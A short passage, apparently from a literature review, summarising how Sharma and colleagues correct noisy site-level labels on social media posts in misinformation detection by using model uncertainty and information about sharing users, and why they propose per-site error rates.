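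Sharma and colleagues try to correct the labels instead. They start with site-level labels for social media posts, then use the model's uncertainty about each post and information about the users who shared it to look for labels that are probably wrong. They observe that sites classed as unreliable published more mixed content than conspiracy sites, and suggest estimating a separate error rate for each site.
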